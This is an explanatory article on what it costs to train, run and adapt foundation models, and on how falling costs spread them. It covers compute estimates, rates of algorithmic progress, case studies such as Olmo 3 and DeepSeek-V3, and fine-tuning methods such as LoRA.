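# How cheap training and inference spread foundation models among companies, open-source projects and cooperative groups

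## What foundation models cost and how they spread

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model, trained on broad data, that its developers or other people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which gave OpenAI's GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters, as one example. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools now run on foundation models.

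Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few organisations can afford that. A software company that wants a model in its product can spend less by renting a model, downloading one, altering one that somebody else paid for, or training a smaller one itself. Published figures for "the cost of a model" differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

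### What developers pay for at each stage

Pretraining comes first and is usually the most expensive stage of the final training. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), has it predict each next token, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. At the largest developers this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

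Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. The developer shows it worked examples, trains it to give answers that people prefer, and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage requires a moderate amount of computation and a lot of labour, although machine-generated data is replacing some of the human work. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Each request uses chips and electricity.

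*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% (including their equity in the company) and electricity 2–6%. The breakdown leaves out data costs, such as licences and annotation, which are hard for outsiders to estimate.

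The hardware share depends on how much of the hardware's price is charged to the training run. A developer still has its chips afterward, so Cottier and colleagues counted only the value the hardware lost during the run. On this basis, GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, including electricity. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, which is closer to what a newcomer would have to raise if it could not rent.

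Neither figure includes the runs that came before the final one. Developers train many trial models to choose their data and settings, and some of these runs fail. There is an unusually full public record of this computing for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the project, of which 6.85 million, or 82%, went to experiments, comparisons and failed runs. This share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% for every post-training stage. The 8.34 million total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different type of chip, used to generate synthetic training data.

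Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, cost more to train. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version. Most of that energy went into generating practice answers during reinforcement learning, which is inference even though it counts as training.

Company accounts also suggest that developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figure was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their finances when they listed on the stock exchange. If most of the money goes toward finding out what works, a follower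 who learns this from publications or from studying a finished model might reach the same result for much less. Such a follower should also spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it properly.

### Compute, and a rule for estimating it

Compute, in the sense that matters here, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. For a standard transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave a rule that needs only two numbers:

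compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains why training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. This adds about 4 operations, twice as many as the prediction, because each layer needs one calculation for its weights and another for its inputs. A model answering requests skips the backward step, so inference takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token.

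The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its main pretraining phase used 5.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this phase ran for 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024 of them, about 977,000 GPU-hours in total. At an H100's maximum speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The run achieved about 30% of that maximum, including time lost to crashes and restarts. At the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the phase cost a little under $2 million. The full 56 days, from the start of training to a tested reasoning model, cost $2.75 million. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for the whole family would cost nearly $17 million,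 still excluding salaries.

The rule assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. The formula should use the smaller number, because the larger one would overstate the compute by a factor of about 18. The rule also leaves out the extra operations that very long inputs require. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offer it as one way for developers to estimate their training compute. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and rate of use. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method.

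### Fixed costs and per-use costs

Training, experiments and research salaries cost the same whether a model ends up with ten users or ten million. Inference costs grow with use. If F is the fixed cost, Q the number of tokens the model produces over its life and v the cost of producing one more, then

average cost per token = F / Q + v

When a developer has many users, F per user is small. Figures compiled by the research group Epoch AI show how the ratio of spending on research computing to spending on inference differs between companies. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, a ratio of about 20 to 1. MiniMax's ratio was nearly 4 to 1 over the first nine months of that year. Anthropic, which has far more paying customers, spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 1.5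 to 1. The Anthropic numbers come from press reports of the company's projections and are less certain than those for the other two companies.

A software company can use the same arithmetic to work out when a model of its own would pay for itself. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft by researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, puts the cost of compute at around $10,000 for adapting an existing model and around $10 million for training one from scratch. If, for illustration, a rented model cost $2 per million tokens and the company could run its own for $1, it would recover the $10,000 after 10 billion tokens and the $10 million after 10 trillion. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, note that the big commercial providers replace their models within months to roughly a year. An organisation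 that trains its own may therefore have to pay the fixed cost again before it has recovered the first outlay.

### Routes to a new organisation

An organisation has several ways to obtain a capability it did not develop. They differ in what the organisation pays and what it controls afterwards.

| Route | What the newcomer pays | What the newcomer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through a service | A price per token | Its own product and instructions; the owner sets the price, the version and the rules |
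| Downloading weights | Chips, bought or rented, and engineers to run them | Where the model runs, which version, and who sees the data |
| Adapting weights | Running costs, plus data and a short training run | The altered weights too, within the terms of the original licence |
| Distilling another model | The stronger model's outputs, plus training on them | The new model's weights, though its skills lean on the stronger model |
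| Training from scratch | All the fixed costs: data, staff, experiments, final run | Data, design, weights and terms of release |

Renting is the quickest way to start using a foundation model and requires almost no hardware. According to Lu and colleagues, its drawbacks are that data leaves the customer's network and that the vendor can raise prices or withdraw a model. Some vendors sell a dedicated copy that runs inside the customer's cloud account. A dedicated copy suits heavy, steady use but is poor value for light use.

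An organisation that downloads a model's weights doesn't pay to train the model but still pays to run it. The Hugging Face draft, using prices from early 2026, lists about $500 a month for a cloud machine that can run a compressed model of up to 32 billion parameters. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it lists $29,000 a month at full precision. Both prices are for a machine that is always on, so an organisation with few requests pays a lot for each answer unless it switches the machine off when it isn't in use.

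Adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch, as Lu and colleagues' data show. SEA-LION, a project that Singapore's government funds, adapted one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 GPU-hours. The Swiss public project Apertus used about 6 million GPU-hours, nearly 80 times as many, to train a model of the same size from scratch on broadly similar chips. SEA-LION could save this much only because Meta had already trained the original model. Meta's first 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 6.4 million GPU-hours to train.

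Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. It also reports that fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of a stronger DeepSeek model cost roughly $10,000. That sum covers one late stage of training, and DeepSeek puts the full run at $5.6 million. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it does work on closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for distillation.

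### Open weights and open source

People can download and adapt a model only if its developer releases the weights, and they often call any such model "open source". In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen. A fully open-source model, such as Olmo, also comes with its training data and code. Some developers fall in between, such as Nvidia, which releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

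The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a similar definition for open-source AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and must have the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data. If the developer cannot legally share some of the data, a complete description of it is enough. The European Commission requires less information about data but is strict about the licence. To qualify for its open-source exemptions, a model must have public weights and public information on its architecture and use, and anyone must be able to use, change and redistribute it freely. Licences that allow only research or cap the number of users do not qualify. A model with a permissive licence and secret training data could therefore meet the Commission's openness requirements but not the Open Source Initiative's.

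Licences affect whether a newcomer trains a model from scratch or adapts an existing one. SEA-LION's team trained its first models from scratch partly because the original Llama licence ruled out commercial use, and began adapting existing models once better terms became available. Today DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires companies that sell inference to sign a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million, according to Lambert. He adds that many such terms have never come before a court.

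The Olmo 3 release includes the training data, the code, the training logs and copies of the model saved at intermediate points. Another group can continue training from one of those copies with its own data, or trace a model's reasoning back to the text it learned from. The group can also learn some of what the project found in its experiments, which used most of the project's compute. It would get little of that know-how from the weights alone.

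### The expectation to test

Many people expect falling costs to spread foundation models widely. They expect software companies to train bespoke models, meaning models trained or adapted for their own product or field. They also expect open-source projects and cooperative groups, in which independent organisations or people pool money, data, computers or labour, to put their own models into products. The main argument is the access effect, in which improving efficiency makes a fixed level of performance affordable on smaller budgets.

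Cheaper training may not be enough, for two reasons. First, frontier models keep getting more expensive to train. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year. Second, a model that a group can afford to build still has to win users. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the market for models that businesses rent through a programming interface. That figure leaves out open-weight models that companies run themselves.

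## Why the same capability gets cheaper to train

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls because chips perform more operations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer operations to get the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a model to correctly classify 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four a year. Training the language model GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that, which is a drop by a factor of about three a year.

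### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i). The training method, f_a, turns those operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here is what developers measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting unseen text. A capability is a real-world task the model can do, such as fixing a bug in a program, and it may appear quite suddenly once performance passes some level.

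Both conversions improve over time, which shifts the whole curve of performance against investment. Every improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives an organisation with a fixed budget a better model (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual who all want to train a model with some "Capability X". At first none of them can afford it. After one round of improvements the large investor can, after the next the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has used the same improvements to train a much better model. It reaches each new capability first because it gets the same improvements as the others and has more to spend. The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that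 nobody can use a model that somebody else trained.

The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples, and whether this would hurt the big firms that held the most data. They wrote performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. An improvement in data efficiency could act like adding a fixed amount of data, f(d + c), or like multiplying the data by a constant, f(a × d). In the general case, it replaces d with some larger amount that depends on d.

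These forms have different consequences for small organisations. A fixed gain worth 10,000 examples greatly helps a project that has 1,000 but makes no visible difference to a firm with 10 million. A constant multiplier leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the multiplier grows with size, the big firm pulls further ahead. The same distinctions apply to money and computing power.

Tucker and colleagues also point out that equal improvements in performance can be worth very different amounts. A recommendation system that raises user engagement by 5% earns far more for a company with a billion users than for a start-up. Some products, such as self-driving cars, have no value until performance passes a threshold, and an improvement that lifts only one or two firms over it makes the market more concentrated.

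Performance ceilings help small organisations. Models have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve the result. Pilz and colleagues point out that some ceilings are practical. A voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands, for example, gains nothing from understanding rare words. Once leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping them, while the access effect continues to help everyone else. For a software company, this may matter more than the frontier does, since many features in ordinary products need only modest skill. A leader can still keep its customers by building the model into products they already use. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a tiny advantage can be worth paying for.

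### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose that the first training run to reach some capability costs C, that a follower has a budget of B, and that the cost of matching the capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the cost is C / gᵗ. The follower can afford it when this equals B, which gives

wait = ln(C / B) / ln(g) years

If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and g is 6, the wait is about 2.6 years. If g is 3, it is about 4.2 years. A follower with $10 million would wait half as long in either case.

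C and B must include the same costs. The $100 million here covers only the final training run, so a follower that must also pay for experiments out of its $1 million has less left for its own final run. In the Olmo 3 project, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours. A follower that split its money the same way would have about $180,000 for its final run and would wait 3.5 years instead of 2.6.

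The leader's later spending does not change how long a follower waits for a capability that already exists, but it raises the starting price of the next one. If the leader's budget grows by a factor of h a year and the follower's stays the same, the follower's wait for the newest capability grows by ln(h) / ln(g) years each year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the wait grows by about half a year each year if g = 6, and by about ten months if g = 3.

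| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait for a $100 million capability reached today | Wait for the newest capability five years from now, if the leader's budget grows 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 13.0 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |

The last column implies a single run costing about $8 billion, and leaders may well stop before spending that much. Followers' budgets can also grow. If both budgets grew 2.4-fold a year, the ratio between them would stay at 100 to 1 and the wait at g = 6 would stay at about 1.7 years. But historically the growth has been uneven. AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and according to Pilz and colleagues most of this came from the largest investors.

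So falling costs can spread every existing capability and still leave small organisations further behind the frontier each year. How far behind they fall depends mainly on g, and estimates of g vary a lot.

### Estimating the yearly gain

The estimate of six comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the researchers first needed a measure of capability that would last. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they fitted a capability number to each model and a difficulty number to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

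They then related capability to the compute used in training:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models that were trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

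That figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, which Ho and colleagues distrust. Including statistical error, their range is 1× to 50×. In the waiting-time example, the wait would be 3.3 years at 4× and a year and a half at 20×. At 1×, better methods would never bring the capability within reach. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9×.

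The estimate covers only the operations in final training runs. It excludes a follower's savings from learning from a stronger model, because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, and it excludes savings from cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues cite research that the GPUs used for machine learning doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, or 1.4× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a fall in cost of about 8.5× a year and cuts the wait to just over two years.

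An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found slower progress. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months (with an uncertainty interval of 2 to 22 months), or fallen 2.8× a year. Over the period it studied, growth in compute improved performance more than better methods did.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that the balance has since shifted. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes post-training. Another user replied that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded it, since the claim covers only "most" models.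 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that better algorithms accounted for a large part of recent gains, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

At the price and chip efficiency of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $180 million, less than outsiders had assumed for models at or near the frontier. This estimate isn't enough to calculate g, which would require the exact compute of successive models. McCandlish also said he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their figures. If he is right, g differs among developers.

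### Smaller runs may gain less

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but say they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that developers with small compute budgets save a smaller proportion.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments on small models, trained with and without the important innovations of those years, explained less than a tenfold gain. The paper estimates from published work that other innovations multiplied this by less than ten, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Training models at several sizes then showed that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew as compute increased.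 By extrapolating this trend to the largest runs, the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

A gain of less than 100 times over eleven years is at most 1.5× a year. At that rate, our follower with $1 million would wait eleven years to afford the capability that cost $100 million to train.

A follower benefits from the compute savings available at the scale at which it trains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer training at the larger scale would report a fourfold gain, while a university group training at the smaller one would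 hardly notice the difference.

According to Davidson, a company probably calculates its yearly gain by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match its new model, then dividing by the compute the new model used. Because the new model usually uses more compute than last year's, the result includes any benefit that appears only at the new scale. Running the new methods with last year's compute would remove this bias. In his example, this lowers the result from about 3× to 2.5×, so the correction is small when a company measures every year. It would be much larger for a follower running at a hundredth of the leader's scale.

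Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much small training runs gained from methods and datasets that anyone could download. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Because prediction error is not directly comparable between models trained on different text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7.

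If the two gains multiply, they total about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. With chips improving by 1.4× a year, the cost would fall about 2.7× a year, and the wait in our example would be 4.7 years. This may be too pessimistic for an organisation with $1 million, which can afford around 5 × 10²³ operations, because the runs were about 100,000 times smaller than Olmo 3's main pretraining phase.

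Much of the gain comes from data, which is encouraging for small organisations in one respect. Collecting and filtering trillions of words is expensive, but once somebody publishes the result, everyone can use it. In Tucker and colleagues' terms, it is closer to the fixed gift. The benefit lasts only as long as somebody keeps publishing good data.

### If the newest methods stay secret

In the simple model, everyone gets every improvement at once. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its 2023 GPT-4 report included almost none of this. When companies don't publish new methods, these spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and other researchers who make the same discovery. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less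 than outside customers pay.

A delay is easy to add to the formula. If new methods reach followers s years late, the wait becomes roughly

wait = ln(C / B) / ln(g) + s

If followers learn new training methods a year late, a hundredfold fall in cost takes them 3.6 years instead of 2.6. If they never learned those methods and found none of their own, they would gain only from cheaper chips, which cut costs by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the same fall would take 13 years. A constant delay is therefore tolerable for most purposes, but permanent secrecy would remove most of the wider access that falling costs bring.

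Companies treat this knowledge as valuable. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, spent time inside Anthropic in 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Publishing can help competitors even when it reveals no methods. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and acknowledged that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

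Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on code from its own systems, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the most recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

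One explanation is that OpenAI found much better training methods and has kept them secret. If so, the cost of matching its newest models may have barely fallen for outsiders, whatever the average trend in published models. But a larger training run can also lower the loss. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated a more ordinary explanation as the default, though gw does not claim to know that it is true. In this explanation, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used much more compute. If that is what happened, a follower could eventually rediscover the research but would still have to pay for the compute.

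There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports concerns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison, and that the test set is small. He doubts that this explains the steep fall.

Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two models from this period with about the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A follower that already had a base model as good as GPT-4o's could have closed much of that gap without paying for pretraining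 again, provided it could work out the reinforcement-learning method.

### What real training runs cost

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known test of these ideas. According to its December 2024 technical report, the complete training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those GPU-hours, and post-training took only 5,000.

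In January 2025 many commentators compared this sum with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had not claimed that it built the model for $5.6 million. According to its report, the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. If DeepSeek's experiments took the same share of computing as Olmo 3's did, the project's computing bill would have been about $31 million. This analogy gives some idea of how much the $5.6 million could leave out, but it is not an estimate of what DeepSeek spent.

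Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the comparison in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that the cost of a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. By his account, DeepSeek's training run was at best on trend. Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China, but his arithmetic is reasonable. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, DeepSeek's $5.6 million is lower by a factor of 5.4, a drop that takes 11 months at g = 6 and a year and a half at g = 3.

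The saving looks larger in comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months before DeepSeek-V3 and had broadly similar scores, but took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train (30.8 million). Much of the difference comes from Llama's dense design, which uses about 11 times as many weights for each token as DeepSeek-V3 does. Meta chose a simple design that was expensive to train, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly the cheapest available method improved. DeepSeek also published its design in detail, so other developers could get the savings without repeating its experiments.

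GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, provides a longer record at a much smaller scale. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, maintains nanochat, an open-source project that includes a contest to match GPT-2's benchmark score as quickly as possible. He estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. In January 2026, nanochat matched its score in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year for seven years.

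If 1.4× of that came from cheaper chips, the remaining 1.8× came from better methods and data. This is close to the 1.9× implied by Patel and Han's experiments and well below Ho and colleagues' 6×. The agreement supports the view that small runs have gained less than large ones, but doesn't prove it, because the studies measure performance differently and cover different periods.

By March 2026, nanochat's training time had fallen to about two hours, at a cost of roughly $48. Karpathy attributed most of that improvement to a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset that Nvidia had filtered and released. The $48 does not include what Nvidia spent on the dataset or the cost of the many trials people ran to find better settings. Because the code and data are public, anyone can rent the chips and check the result.

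A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, uses a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Contestants cut its training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. The implied g is far higher partly because the starting code used a recipe that was already several years old, so some of the gain was catching up. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* lists further reasons for caution. The public record contains only the ideas that worked, and methods that speed up such a small model may not help in a frontier run. Contestants also optimise for one fixed target, whereas a company training a model for its own product has to find settings that suit its data.

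## Building on an existing model instead of training a new one

Pretraining took more than 95% of the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. An organisation that starts from downloaded weights skips that stage and pays only to change the model. It can change the model in several ways, and most projects combine them.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers

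loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the answer. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where the answer differs from what it would have written.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new model of the same size. The computing is cheap and can cost far less than the data. For a company with 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each and an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the chip efficiency of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, that takes less than half a GPU-hour and costs about a dollar. Trial runs and repeated passes might raise the cost to $50. If people wrote the answers for $5 each, the data would cost $50,000.

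Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Training has to store each weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and some running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 GPU.

A few thousand examples can teach a model a format, a tone or a narrow task, but they add little knowledge. If the example answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, it may learn to guess confidently. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) discusses this risk.

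### Low-rank adapters

Many current models have tens of billions of parameters, which makes full fine-tuning impractical in many cases, according to MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

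where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, usually a small number. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, the number of trained parameters is

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

LoRA trains 0.8% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and only these need gradients and running averages. The frozen 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the whole job usually fits on one H100. Training produces a small file that the developer can store separately or add into the original weights.

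Freezing the weights reduces the arithmetic by much less. It removes only the 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token that calculate how to change the weights. The remaining two-thirds of the compute matches the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to experiments by the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

An adapter that is too small runs out of capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, trained adapters of different ranks to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters also work worse if the developer attaches them only to a model's attention layers, and that LoRA needs a learning rate (the size of each update) about ten times larger than full fine-tuning does. Both companies sell services for customising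 models, so they have an interest in these results. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues write in *LoFT* that LoRA can still be less accurate than full fine-tuning and often takes longer to train. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so a company that tests an adapter only on its own task could miss differences on other tasks.

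### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on raw text from one field, such as medical literature or a company's manuals, and needs no example prompts or answers. The model predicts each next token, as in the original pretraining, and usually all of its weights can change. This adds to its knowledge of the field. The cost grows with the amount of text. SEA-LION's 76,000 GPU-hours of training would cost about $150,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

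The main danger is forgetting. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the new text, so training can overwrite weights that other skills depend on. Developers therefore mix in general data:

loss = λ × loss on field text + (1 − λ) × loss on general text

where λ is the share of field text. A lower λ protects old skills but slows the learning of new material.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* measured this trade-off by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the lab's internal documents. Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so the lab made its own general data by having Qwen3-8B answer prompts from a public chat collection. The lab then tested how well the model knew the documents and followed instructions.

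| Training | Knowledge of the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

No mix of data kept the model's original score for following instructions. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Using the original model as a teacher cheaply restored most of the lost behaviour (last row).

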